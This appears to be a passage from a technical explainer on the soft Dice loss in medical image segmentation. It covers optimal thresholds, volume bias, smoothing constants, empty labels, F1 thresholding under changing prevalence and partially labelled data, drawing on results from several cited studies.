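The proof starts by cutting a map of outputs at every level between 0 and 1, which gives a family of masks whose average is the map. The map's soft Dice score is then a weighted average of the masks' Dice scores, with larger masks counting more. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no soft map scores higher than the best mask. A soft map can match the best mask only if almost every cut gives an optimal mask.

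Another theorem supports their statement that soft Dice is "calibrated to" Dice. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so networks can only approach the minimum of the loss. As they do, their masks approach the best Dice score, whatever fixed threshold between 0 and 1 the user chooses. This guarantee is what a developer wants when the mask is the final output. It also explains why moving the threshold on a well-trained Dice network changes so little.

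Researchers already knew that the best threshold for the F1 score in ordinary classification is half the best achievable score. *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* (Nordström, Hult and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to masks and adds two others. Since no Dice score exceeds 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5, so the mask with the best Dice score is at least as large as the mask with the best accuracy. And if the size of the mask is fixed in advance, the masks containing the most probable pixels score best on both accuracy and Dice, so the two metrics differ only in how large the best mask is.

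Anyone who has the true probabilities can therefore compute the threshold by sorting the pixels from most to least probable, adding them to the mask one at a time, and calculating the Dice score after each addition. The threshold is half the highest score, so it varies from image to image. A pixel with a probability of 0.4 is left out of the mask if the best attainable score is 0.9 (a threshold of 0.45), but included if the rest of the image is so unclear that the best score is 0.6 (a threshold of 0.3). The threshold depends on the difficulty of the image and doesn't account for the harm done by a missed tumour.

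To check that gradient descent finds these solutions, Nordström and colleagues ran it directly on the pixel values, without a network. They used outlines of nine pelvic structures in 19 patients, each drawn by five experts, and 9,000 synthetic images with varying amounts of blur. The random starting values were on average 0.5 from the predicted optimum. After 20 steps, the average distance had fallen to 0.001 for the bladder but only to 0.417 for the penile bulb, where it reached zero, to three decimals, by step 200. The experiment confirms the mathematics of the loss but does not test whether a network that must generalise to new scans gets as close.

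### A certain core and an uncertain ring

An invented example shows the consequences, with all figures calculated from the formula for S. In an image of 100 pixels, a core of 10 is certainly tumour, each of the 20 pixels in a ring around it has probability r of being tumour, and the other 70 are certainly background. The expected tumour volume is 10 + 20r pixels.

Marking only the core gives a score of 20/(20 + 20r), or 1/(1 + r). Marking the ring as well gives (20 + 40r)/(40 + 20r), or (1 + 2r)/(2 + r). The two scores are equal when 2r² + 2r − 1 = 0, which gives r = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The score there is about 0.732, twice the ring's probability, as the theorem requires.

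| Ring probability r | Score, ring at 0 | Score, ring at r | Score, ring at 1 | Optimal volume | Expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.738 | 0.696 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.366 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 10 to 30 | 17.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.750 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.782 | 0.846 | 30 | 22 |

The true probabilities, in the third column, are never the single best answer. At r = 0.3 the optimal prediction has a volume of 10 pixels where 16 are expected, and at r = 0.4 it has 30 where 18 are expected. The predicted volume triples while the expected volume grows by 2 pixels. If the ring became slightly more suspicious from one scan to the next, a clinician reading the volume would see either no change or an alarming jump.

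Adding up the correct probabilities fixes this, but thresholding them at 0.5 does not, because that gives a volume of 10 in the first three rows.

Nordström and colleagues prove how large the error can become. If v is the expected share of the image that is foreground, the share marked by the best mask lies between v² and 1, and no narrower bounds hold in general. An image built on the pattern they use for the extreme case shows why. Sixteen of its 100 pixels are certainly foreground and each of the other 84 has a probability of 2/7, so the expected volume is 40 pixels. Marking only the 16 certain pixels scores 32/56, or 0.571, and marking the entire image scores 80/140, which is the same. The best mask is therefore the whole image if the 84 pixels become very slightly more probable, and the 16 pixels alone if they become slightly less probable.

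The volume bias is less extreme with real outlines, but it can still be serious. Nordström, Hult and colleagues used the same pelvic data and 1,018 chest scans in which four experts had outlined lung nodules. They averaged the experts' masks to estimate the probabilities, computed the best masks from them, and divided the volume of each mask by the expected volume. A ratio of 1 means no volume bias.

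| Structure | Best mask for accuracy, mean ratio | Best mask for Dice, mean ratio | Best mask for Dice, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.04 |
| Prostate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.01 |
| Anal canal | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.88 to 1.56 |
| Neurovascular bundles | 0.78 | 1.27 | 1.07 to 1.48 |
| Lung nodules | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.45 to 4.00 |

Optimizing for Dice does not distort the volume of the bladder, whose edge is easy to see. The experts drew the neurovascular bundles, which are thin strands, quite differently from one another. For these, the best Dice mask is 27% too large on average, and the best accuracy mask is 22% too small. For the nodules, the best accuracy masks have a small average volume error only because large errors in both directions cancel.

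A simple example reproduces the ratio of 4. If one expert outlines a nodule and the other three mark nothing, every pixel in the outline has a probability of 0.25, and the expected volume is a quarter of the outline. Marking the whole outline gives a Dice score of 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2 and the mask includes the whole outline. A network trained to this optimum would assign a probability of 1 to a nodule that three of the four experts did not mark.

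### Averaged labels and expected scores

These results depend on which of two definitions of the Dice score is used when labels are uncertain. The first averages the possible annotations and then compares the mask with that average, as in the formula for S. The second compares the mask with each possible annotation and then averages the scores. The order makes no difference for cross-entropy and accuracy, but it can for Dice because the size of the annotation appears in the denominator. Nordström and colleagues show that the two definitions agree when every possible annotation has the same volume, and nearly agree when the volume varies little.

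Suppose the ring in the example is either wholly present or wholly absent, perhaps because annotators disagree about whether swollen tissue counts as tumour. The annotation then contains 30 pixels with probability r, and 10 otherwise. A mask of the core alone scores 20/40 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its expected score is 1 − r/2. A mask that includes the ring scores 1 and 20/40, for an expected score of 1/2 + r/2. The second mask is better only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.4, the expected scores are 0.80 for the core alone and 0.70 for the core and ring, so the better mask excludes the ring, whereas averaging the labels before computing the score favours including it.

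In *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice*, Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) used the expected score. They found its minimum hard to derive, so they explored it numerically. They simulated a core whose label was certain, surrounded by an uncertain region whose size they varied. The best output was always 0 or 1. When the region was a single block, the best output switched from 0 to 1 at a foreground probability of 0.5, whatever the block's size. When they divided the region into 4 or 16 parts that could be foreground independently of each other, the switch came at a lower probability, and lower still if the region was large.

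The two definitions give closer results as the number of independent parts grows, because the total volume then varies less. In the example with a core of 10 and a ring of 20, the optimal prediction includes the ring when its probability is above 0.50 if the ring is one block, about 0.40 if it has four independent parts, and about 0.37 if it has sixteen. The threshold for averaged labels is 0.366. Annotators usually can't infer much about where to draw one side of a tumour's outline from the other side, so Bertels and colleagues consider several independent regions more realistic than one. They therefore expected networks trained on soft Dice to overestimate volumes more often than underestimate them.

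The definition that applies depends on the training data. If developers train on averaged masks, the half-of-best threshold is exact. But most datasets have one annotation per image, and *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* acknowledges that training on them approximates the expected score. The threshold is then a good guide when annotators disagree about where an edge runs, but a poor one when they disagree about whether a structure is present. When they disagree about presence, the score also depends on how the software treats empty annotations.

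### Volume errors in trained networks

Bertels and colleagues tested the prediction in 2019 on four tasks. Two involved finding wisdom teeth on 400 dental X-rays and brain tumours in 285 patients from the BRATS 2018 competition. In both, experts had drawn their outlines on the same images that the network received. The other two tasks were harder. In ISLES 2017, with 43 patients, the network received scans taken before a stroke treatment and had to predict which tissue would be dead afterwards, without information about how the treatment went. In ISLES 2018, with 94 patients, it had to find damage on CT that experts had outlined on MRI.

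They trained three models on each task: a logistic regression on the values at each pixel, a small convolutional network, and a U-Net, which is the standard architecture for medical segmentation. They trained each model once with cross-entropy and once with soft Dice, using five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the training five times and tests on a different fifth of the data each time. The table gives the U-Net results. The volume error is the average predicted volume minus the true one, where the predicted volume is the sum of the model's outputs.

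| Task | Volume error, cross-entropy | Volume error, soft Dice | Dice score, cross-entropy | Dice score, soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth | +9 pixels | −19 pixels | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Brain tumours (BRATS 2018) | −6.8 ml | −1.9 ml | 0.763 | 0.826 |
| Stroke, after treatment (ISLES 2017) | −2.9 ml | +13.4 ml | 0.177 | 0.343 |
| Stroke, from CT (ISLES 2018) | −0.9 ml | +5.4 ml | 0.454 | 0.527 |

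Soft Dice gave the higher Dice score on every task, as the theory predicts. On the two stroke tasks it also overestimated the volume. The half-of-best rule makes the size of the ISLES 2017 error plausible. If 0.343 is near the best score attainable on a typical scan, the threshold under this rule is about 0.17, so the mask includes tissue with less than a one-in-five chance of dying.

For brain tumours the result was reversed: the network trained with cross-entropy had the larger bias, a significant underestimate of 6.8 ml. Bertels and colleagues suggest that this network was hard to train because foreground was rare. Cross-entropy has the right optimum, but a given training run may not reach it.

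Weaker models had far larger errors under soft Dice. Logistic regression overestimated brain tumour volume by 276 ml with soft Dice but underestimated it by 2.8 ml with cross-entropy. The small network overestimated it by 20 ml with soft Dice. A model that uses only each pixel's brightness cannot distinguish tumour from similar-looking healthy tissue, so many more pixels have intermediate probabilities for that model, even though the tumours are just as visible in the images. The optimum depends on the probability of tumour given the information the model can use, so a limited model adds uncertainty beyond what is in the images.

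This suggests that better networks should have less bias, and the 2021 study largely supports this. Bertels and colleagues added a larger U-Net, similar to the design that had done well at BRATS. On ISLES 2017, its error under soft Dice was 2.5 ml, down from 13.4 ml, and no longer statistically significant. On ISLES 2018, it was 6.4 ml and still significant. Training first with cross-entropy and then with soft Dice gave broadly similar results. For the larger U-Net, the next table also gives the volume of the cross-entropy mask thresholded at 0.5 and the average absolute error per patient.

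| Task | Mean error, cross-entropy, outputs summed | Mean error, cross-entropy, cut at 0.5 | Mean error, soft Dice, cut at 0.5 | Absolute error, cross-entropy, outputs summed | Absolute error, soft Dice, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRATS 2018 | −3.2 ml | −8.9 ml | −3.9 ml | 19.7 ml | 12.1 ml |
| ISLES 2017 | +0.2 ml | −13.2 ml | +2.5 ml | 26.1 ml | 21.7 ml |
| ISLES 2018 | +3.6 ml | −6.2 ml | +6.4 ml | 12.4 ml | 10.7 ml |

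Cross-entropy loses its advantage if the user measures the volume of the model's mask instead of summing its outputs. This mistake is easy to make because most software displays and stores the mask.

Even with the outputs summed, cross-entropy's volume estimates for individual patients had a larger average absolute error than those of soft Dice. Its errors were large in both directions but mostly cancelled, so its mean error was small. That makes it a good choice for a trial that compares the average lesion volume of two groups. For a doctor deciding about one patient, the absolute error matters more, and on this evidence the larger network did better when trained on soft Dice. With the smaller U-Net, cross-entropy had the lower absolute error on ISLES 2017 (23.2 ml, against 36.2 ml for soft Dice), so the result depends on how good the network is.

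Bertels and colleagues conclude that state-of-the-art networks often reduce the uncertainty enough to make soft Dice acceptable even for estimating volumes. That seems reasonable for tumours on MRI, but their evidence is weaker for tasks like ISLES 2017, where the results could owe a lot to chance because there were only 43 patients. They also measured the errors on the same held-out patients they used to decide when to stop training. They recommend checking the volumes any trained model predicts and recalibrating them if necessary.

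### A better loss or a better threshold

Soft Dice gave higher Dice scores in all these comparisons. *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* reports the same for a wider set of losses on six tasks, including segmenting polyps in colonoscopy images and small lesions in the brain's white matter. Losses modelled on Dice or Jaccard beat both plain and weighted cross-entropy, and did not differ significantly from one another. The paper also proves that accuracy, even with separate weights for foreground and background, can be arbitrarily far from Dice. For example, if an image of a million pixels contains a lesion of 100 pixels, a mask that covers the lesion and 10,000 other pixels has an accuracy of 99% but a Dice score of 0.02. The paper concludes that no weighting makes cross-entropy a substitute for Dice.

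The threshold rule suggests another explanation, that the networks may have learned the probabilities well enough but users then applied the wrong threshold. Cross-entropy trains a network to estimate the true probabilities. Thresholding these at half the best attainable Dice score gives the mask with the best Dice score, while the usual threshold of 0.5 gives the most accurate mask. Weighting the classes would not fix this, because a weight moves the effective threshold by the same amount in every image, while the best threshold differs between images.

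*Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* tests this on three organs from TotalSegmentator, a public collection of outlined scans. The outlines were distorted with smooth random displacements at four strengths, to look as if drawn by someone with shaky hands. Under this kind of noise, the true probability map is the clean mask blurred by a Gaussian filter, and the expected volume stays almost the same. In five-fold experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy did systematically worse than those trained with soft Dice at the usual threshold, but as well or better when the threshold was computed for each image.

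This is good evidence that much of cross-entropy's disadvantage comes from the threshold used to turn probabilities into a mask, at least for large organs and simulated noise. Training on cross-entropy and then adjusting the threshold would also spare developers some trouble, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits and soft Dice is not, which may explain why training on soft Dice is sometimes unstable. The worst-case proof does not contradict this evidence, because it compares the scores of finished masks and does not rule out that thresholding correct probabilities at the right value gives a good mask. But the probabilities could still be poor, and no threshold will recover a tiny lesion that cross-entropy training has failed to pick up.

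Training on soft Dice also doesn't always produce the higher Dice score expected from its optimum. In 2026 Lux and colleagues trained networks to outline breast masses in the INbreast mammograms. They did 25 runs with each loss and averaged the test results of the five that had done best in validation. The Dice score was 66.2% with cross-entropy and 64.9% with soft Dice, a gap well within the variation between runs. Training on the sum of the two losses gave 71.8%. Soft Dice did produce worse probabilities than cross-entropy, with an average log loss on the test images of 0.057 compared with 0.019.

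### When the optimum matches the truth

If every true probability is 0 or 1, the best attainable Dice score is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Soft Dice and cross-entropy then have the same optimum, the true mask, and its sum is the true volume. When only a few pixels are uncertain, the soft Dice optimum is wrong only at those pixels. The volume bias is the sum of 1 − η over the uncertain pixels that enter the mask, minus the sum of η over those that stay out. This bias is small relative to the volume of a large organ with a thin blurred edge, even though none of the outputs along that edge is the true probability. It can be larger relative to the volume of a small lesion, which may consist mostly of edge.

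Developers who have several outlines of the same scans can estimate the bias before training, as Nordström, Hult and colleagues did for the pelvic structures. A ratio near 1, as for the bladder, suggests that disagreement between annotators will cause little bias, but the estimate doesn't include uncertainty due to information missing from the network's input. Five experts might agree closely on where a stroke destroyed tissue from a scan taken afterwards, while a network given only the earlier scan would still face all the uncertainty of ISLES 2017.

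## Deciding which pixels or cases the Dice loss is computed over

Under the soft Dice loss, the threshold for a pixel is half the best attainable Dice score, which depends on which pixels are included in the formula's sums. The sums may cover a single example, one image, a batch of images or a whole dataset. Suppose a scan shows a suspected lesion with a clear outline and a 0.3 probability of being real, and the rest of the scan is certainly healthy. The table gives the best output for the pixels inside the outline. The smoothing constant is the number that many implementations add to the numerator and the denominator.

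| Sums cover | Smoothing constant | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | None | 1 |
| One pixel | Any positive value | 0 |
| One image | None | 1 |
| One image | Any positive value | 0 |
| Many images, best Dice score 0.5 | None | 1 |
| Many images, best Dice score 0.8 | None | 0 |

Readers often cannot tell from a paper which row applies. *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels* (Tilborghs, Bertels and colleagues, 2022) found only one earlier paper that described exactly how its Dice loss handled the batch. Most papers did not mention the smoothing constant either.

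### One example at a time

Li, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks*, applied the loss to text, where positives can be very rare. SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, has 82 negative examples for every positive one. Their basic version computes a Dice coefficient for each example separately and averages the results. Each sum then has a single term, so the loss has ordinary components L₁ and L₀. For an output q and a smoothing constant g they are

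L₁(q) = (1 − q) / (1 + q + g) for a positive example

L₀(q) = q / (q + g) for a negative example

Without the constant, L₀ is 1 for every output above zero. The loss then scores only positive examples, so the best output is 1 for any example that could be positive, as with the log loss on tumour pixels alone. Li and colleagues noticed that negative examples then contribute nothing, and set g to 1.

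For any positive g, the expected loss is η/(1 + g) at q = 0 and (1 − η)/(1 + g) at q = 1. As q increases, the slope can change sign only from positive to negative, so the minimum is always at q = 0 or q = 1. The best output is 1 if η is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

Averaging single-example Dice coefficients leads to the decisions with the highest accuracy, which use a threshold of 0.5. The best threshold for F1 is lower unless a perfect score is possible, so this average does not optimise F1, even though Li and colleagues present the loss as a soft version of F1. They also describe a version that sums over a set of examples before dividing, which does approximate F1.

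Li and colleagues also follow V-Net in squaring the terms in the denominator. With g = 1, the components become (1 − q)²/(2 + q²) and q²/(1 + q²), and the best output is no longer 0 or 1. It is about 0.05 for a true probability of 0.1, 0.41 for 0.5 and 0.92 for 0.9. These values are distorted, but they rise steadily with the true probability, so in principle a user could convert them back to true probabilities.

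Their final variant replaces q with q(1 − q)^α to give less weight to examples that are already easy for the model. In the formula as printed, with α = 1, this product is largest at q = 0.5, so the best output for a certainly positive example is 0.5. A certainly negative example has zero loss at an output of either 0 or 1. Training that starts from low outputs may never reach the solution at 1, but users should still not read the outputs as probabilities.

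The reported gains in F1 are mostly small. Fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with cross-entropy gave an F1 of 64.95 on Quoref, another reading comprehension dataset. The squared Dice loss gave 66.88 and the final variant 67.52. For finding names in English news text, the F1 scores for the three losses, in the same order, were 93.04, 93.17 and 93.33. On a five-way sentiment task judged by accuracy, cross-entropy did best, with 55.57% against 54.63% for the squared Dice loss and 55.19% for the final variant.

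One of their experiments casts doubt on rarity as the explanation. They varied the share of positives in a paraphrase-detection dataset of question pairs. The squared Dice loss raised F1 by 0.60 when half of the augmented training pairs were positive, but by only 0.14 when 21% were. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For part-of-speech tagging of tweets, the best variant has an F1 of 92.58, below both its precision (92.87) and its recall (93.54), although F1 always lies between the two. The main results don't include a cross-entropy model with a threshold tuned for F1, which would have been a fairer comparison.

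### Scans without a lesion

When the sums cover one image, a scan without foreground serves as the negative example. The overlap and the annotated volume are both zero, so the loss is P/(P + ε), where P is the sum of the network's outputs and ε is the smoothing constant. Its derivative with respect to any output is ε/(P + ε)². The table gives the loss and derivative for a healthy scan in which the outputs sum to 1,000 pixels.

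| Smoothing constant ε | Loss | Derivative for each output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 1.000 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 0.999 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Without a constant, marking healthy tissue as diseased in a healthy scan doesn't increase the loss, and a very small constant barely changes this. In theory, any positive constant makes an empty prediction the best one for a scan that is probably healthy. But with ε = 0.00001, the loss on a healthy scan stays close to 1 until the outputs sum to roughly 0.00001, which is unlikely to happen in a network with a million sigmoid outputs. *Loss functions*, a documentation page for the open-source medical imaging library MONAI, lists 0.00001 as the default constant in both the numerator and the denominator. By default, MONAI also computes a separate Dice loss for each image in the batch.

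The network still learns what healthy tissue looks like from the background of scans that contain lesions, but it learns little about features found mainly in healthy scans, such as a harmless cyst or an imaging artefact that resembles a tumour. In a screening programme, where nearly all scans are healthy, these features could cause many of the false alarms.

When a model is trained on patches, many of them contain no tumour even if every patient has one. *On the dice loss variants and sub-patching* (Kervadec and de Bruijne, 2023) found that these empty patches lead to divisions by zero in the plain Dice loss, V-Net's squared version and a version that weights classes by size. An equivalent problem occurs in text. *Query-Based Named Entity Recognition* (2019) sums the Dice loss over the words of a sentence to find where a name of a given type begins. If the sentence has no such name, the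 loss penalises a false detection only through its smoothing constant.

A tiny constant can have a large effect if the loss takes the logarithm of the Dice score. *Multiview and Multiclass Image Segmentation using Deep Learning in Fetal Echocardiography* (2021) used the average of (−ln Dice)^0.3, together with cross-entropy, to segment structures in ultrasound images of the fetal heart. Training succeeded on single views. On two views combined, where some images lacked some labels, the validation Dice score of several structures suddenly fell to zero while the loss kept improving.

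They traced the collapse to a constant of about 10⁻⁷ in the numerator. For an image that lacks the label, the Dice part of this loss is about 2.56 if the network's outputs sum to 1,000, and zero if it outputs nothing. For an image that has the label, it is 0.64 at a Dice score of 0.8 and about 2.56 if the network outputs nothing. If the network cannot tell the two kinds of image apart, outputting nothing everywhere gives the lower average loss once about 43% of the images lack the label. Removing the constant from the numerator stopped the collapse, because the Dice score for an absent label is then zero whatever the network outputs. But the Dice part then no longer penalizes the network for marking a structure that is absent.

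### Larger constants and pooled batches

Tilborghs and colleagues propose a constant ε large enough for empty images to affect training. They chose it by matching the derivative for background pixels in empty images to the derivative in images with a lesion. If a lesion has 1,000 pixels and the outputs also sum to 1,000, with half of that total inside the lesion, each background pixel has a derivative of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The derivative is the same for an empty image with ε = 1,000, as the last row of the table above shows. They therefore set ε to the average foreground volume.

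A constant of this size also changes the best mask for images with foreground. The threshold is still half the best score, but the constant raises that score and therefore the threshold. In the earlier example of a 10-pixel core and a 20-pixel ring with a tumour probability of 0.4, the expected volume was 18 pixels and the best mask included the ring. With ε = 18, the core alone scores 0.826 and the core with the ring scores 0.818, so the best mask leaves the ring out. As ε grows, the threshold approaches 0.5 and the loss approaches the summed absolute error divided by ε.

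This weakens the penalty most for missing small lesions. On one brain tumour dataset, the rule gave a constant of 12,412 voxels, or about 99 ml. Missing a lesion of 500 voxels (4 ml) completely would then give a loss of 0.04, compared with 1 under the ordinary Dice loss.

The other remedy is to add up the overlaps and volumes over the whole batch before dividing. A healthy scan then shares its denominator with scans that contain lesions, so marking healthy tissue as lesion increases the loss. MONAI offers this as an option. Each nnU-Net configuration has its own "batch_dice" setting, which nnU-Net's *explanation plans files* describes as pretending that all samples in the batch are one image. Anyone comparing two nnU-Net models should check whether both used the same setting.

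Tilborghs and colleagues tested both remedies on the 285 patients of BRATS 2018, 75 with a lower-grade glioma and 210 with a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type. During training they replaced the annotations of all lower-grade tumours with empty masks. If a network learned from the empty masks, it should leave lower-grade tumours unmarked in new patients. Otherwise it should outline them.

With the loss computed per image and a constant of 10⁻⁷, the network ignored the empty masks. It outlined lower-grade tumours with a Dice score of 0.88, about as well as a network trained on complete annotations. Pooling the loss over batches of four or eight images lowered the Dice score on these tumours to 0.20 and made the predicted volume more than 90 ml too small on average. A large constant, here 8,789 voxels, had much the same effect, with volumes 88 to 96 ml too small.

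Both remedies also lowered the Dice score for glioblastoma outlines from 0.89 to about 0.83, because the networks misclassified some glioblastomas as lower-grade tumours. The same pattern appeared in heart scans of 100 patients when the heart muscle annotations were removed from one phase of the heartbeat. Networks trained with the per-image loss and the tiny constant underestimated the muscle's volume in that phase by 5 ml, compared with 129 ml with pooling and 131 ml with the large constant.

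This is good evidence that the implementation determines whether a network learns from empty masks. It is less clear how well the remedies prevent false alarms on healthy patients. Telling two kinds of tumour apart is probably harder than telling a tumour from healthy tissue, so the remedies could work better on healthy patients than these figures suggest. But only about a quarter of the BRATS patients had empty masks, whereas almost every scan in screening would have one.

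Pooling helps least in that situation, because the loss still has a zero derivative on a batch with no lesion if it has no constant. If 5% of scans contain a lesion and developers sample scans at random, 90% of batches of two scans and 66% of batches of eight contain no lesion. Oversampling scans with lesions helps, but it also changes the prevalence that the network learns from.

Pooling all pixels in a batch into the same totals gives large lesions more influence. Averaging per-image scores gives every image equal weight, but missing a small lesion still barely lowers the score if the same image contains a large one. Suppose a scan has one lesion of 1,000 pixels and another of 10. If a model finds the first exactly and misses the second, its Dice score is 0.995, whereas the average of the two lesions' separate scores is 0.5. *Learning to Look Closer* (Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues, 2025)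 therefore proposes a loss for small brain lesions that scores each lesion separately.

### Summing over classes and leaving out the background

Some implementations also pool the classes of an image into one ratio. If the background is one of the classes and a softmax makes the probabilities at each pixel sum to 1, the denominator is always twice the number of pixels, and the loss reduces to one minus the average probability given to the correct class. Giving probability 1 to the most probable class at each pixel minimises this loss, so the loss has the same threshold as accuracy and no longer favours rare classes.

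*On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it* tested a scaled version of this loss as a simple imitation of the Dice loss. On three structures in heart MRI, a network trained with the simple loss and plain gradient descent reached an average Dice score of 82.1%, against 81.6% for the ordinary Dice loss. These structures are fairly large and easy to see, so most pixels have true probabilities near 0 or 1 and different thresholds give similar masks. The result is therefore weak evidence about small or uncertain lesions.

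Many developers leave the background out of the Dice loss. MONAI includes it by default, but its documentation says that excluding it can help convergence when the foreground is small, because the background can overwhelm the signal. MONAI excludes it by deleting the first channel from both the prediction and the annotation.

Leaving the background out of the Dice loss is harmless for the background output under a softmax, because that output is always one minus the sum of the others. With an independent sigmoid for each channel, no part of the loss depends on the background output, so its channel stays untrained. If the software later assigns each pixel to the channel with the highest output, an arbitrary background value can remove a real lesion from the prediction or leave a false one in. Biom3d, another segmentation toolkit, avoids the problem in its combined loss by removing the background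 from the Dice part only when the softmax is on. MONAI turns both softmax and sigmoid off by default, so users who pass in raw logits have to choose one.

Keeping the background also gives some protection on healthy scans. With a softmax, every false foreground pixel also lowers the background's overlap. In a healthy scan of a million pixels, the background's Dice loss has a derivative of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each false foreground output, before averaging over channels. That is far more than the 10⁻¹¹ from the foreground channel, but 500 times less than in the scan with a 1,000-pixel lesion. Adding cross-entropy helps too, because it penalises each false foreground pixel separately. MONAI's combined loss gives the two parts equal weight, and its option to exclude the background applies only to the Dice part.

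### F1 over a set of patients

The sums in the Dice loss can also run over patients, with one output per patient, such as the probability that the patient has a disease. The Dice score is then the F1 score. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove that if the outputs are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is again half the maximum F1.

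Suppose 5% of patients have the disease and a model that knows only this prevalence gives everyone a probability of 0.05. Flagging nobody gives an F1 of zero, flagging a random half gives about 0.091, and flagging everyone gives 2 × 0.05/(1 + 0.05), or about 0.095. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everyone gives an uninformative model its best F1, however rare the disease. A team that tunes a weak model's threshold for F1 may therefore end up flagging almost every patient.

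They found this effect when assigning 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles. If the model has lost the features that identify a rare label, it assigns that label to a large share of the articles at the threshold that maximises the average of the per-label F1 scores. This failure is hard to see in the average, because the label's F1 would be close to zero in any case. If evaluators instead pool the counts for all labels into one F1, the model can end up never assigning the label, even with the same probabilities.

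Whether a patient is flagged can also depend on who else is in the group. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If every other case in the group has a lower probability, the best F1 decision flags it. If the group is large and all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is half that, 1/3, and the case is not flagged. The patient's own risk is the same in both groups, so hardly anyone would defend this as a medical rule.

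As with masks, a well-chosen threshold can replace a special training loss. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that any score that ranks cases in the same order as the true probabilities works as well as the probabilities themselves. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows the benefit of choosing the threshold after training, using 100,000 examples from an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset where the best possible F1 is 67.5%. No classifier exceeded 58.0% at its default threshold, but two support vector machines reached the optimum with tuned thresholds. Logistic regression reached at most 56.5% because it could not represent the shape of the classes and so ranked cases poorly, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

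### When the disease becomes rarer

The F1 threshold changes with prevalence even if the test and the disease stay the same. In an invented example, a test gives 60% of people with the disease a high result, 30% a medium one and 10% a low one. For people without the disease, the shares are 2%, 18% and 80%.

| Prevalence | Probability of disease after a high result | After a medium result | Best F1 | F1 threshold | Results flagged |
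|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.43 | High and medium |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 | High |
| 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.22 | 0.11 | High |
| 0.05% | 0.015 | 0.0008 | 0.029 | 0.014 | High |

As the disease becomes rarer, the F1 rule flags people at lower and lower risk. In the last row, it flags people with a 1.5% chance of disease. A threshold based on harm doesn't change with prevalence. If misses are four times as bad as false alarms, it stays at 0.2, as before, so at a prevalence of 0.5% or below this test should not flag anyone.

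Lipton and colleagues also give the rule in a form that separates the evidence from the prevalence. To flag a person, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common their result is among people with the disease than among people without it, must be at least J(1 − b)/b, where b is the prevalence and J is the best Jaccard index, the overlap of flagged and diseased people divided by their union. The required ratio rises from 0.75 at 50% prevalence to 8.3 at 5% and 24 at 0.5%. A medium result has a ratio of 1.7, which is enough only at 50% prevalence, while a high result has a ratio of 30, which is enough at all three. A rarer disease requires stronger evidence, even though the F1 rule accepts a lower final probability.

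Developers often train and test on datasets with a far higher proportion of positive cases than is found in the clinic. If they tune this test on a balanced dataset, they will flag both high and medium results. In a population of 100,000 with 0.5% prevalence, they would then find 450 of the 500 people with the disease but flag 19,900 healthy people, for an F1 of 0.04. If they flagged only high results, they would find 300 of the 500 and flag 1,990 healthy people.

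If the probabilities are right, developers can choose a new F1 threshold without new diagnoses by sorting patients by probability and scoring each cutoff, as they would with pixels. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves that the best threshold exists and is unique, and estimates it from unlabelled cases. But a model trained at 5% prevalence will still output 0.61 after a high result in a population where the correct probability is 0.13. If the disease still produces the same results and only its frequency has changed, developers can correct this by multiplying the odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here about 0.095.

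## Training when only some classes are labelled

Suppose annotators mark 70% of the positive cases in a dataset, chosen at random, and the developer counts every unmarked case as negative. A case with true probability η of being positive is labelled positive with probability 0.7η. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so its optimum is 0.7η, and a model that reaches it outputs 0.35 for a case whose true probability is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only cases with a true probability above 0.71.

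Dividing the outputs by 0.7 corrects the error if the developer knows the marking rate and the rate is the same for every case. The developer can't work out the rate from the labels alone, because a probability of 0.5 with 70% marking produces the same labels as a probability of 0.35 with complete marking. Finding the rate requires outside information, such as a second, careful reading of a random sample.

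A labelling rate that varies between cases does more harm, because dividing by the average rate does not correct for it. Suppose 60% of tumours are large, and annotators mark 90% of the large ones but only 40% of the small ones. The average rate is still 70%. If a suspected tumour has a true probability of 0.5, dividing the classifier's output by 0.7 gives 0.64 for a large tumour and 0.29 for a small one.

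### The mixing matrix

Cid-Sueiro (2012), in *Proper Losses for Learning from Partial Labels*, treats such problems with a mixing matrix M, which relates the true class to the observed label. It has one column for each true class and one row for each label an annotator might give. For the example above it is:

| Observed label | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 0.7 | 0 |
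| Unmarked | 0.3 | 1 |

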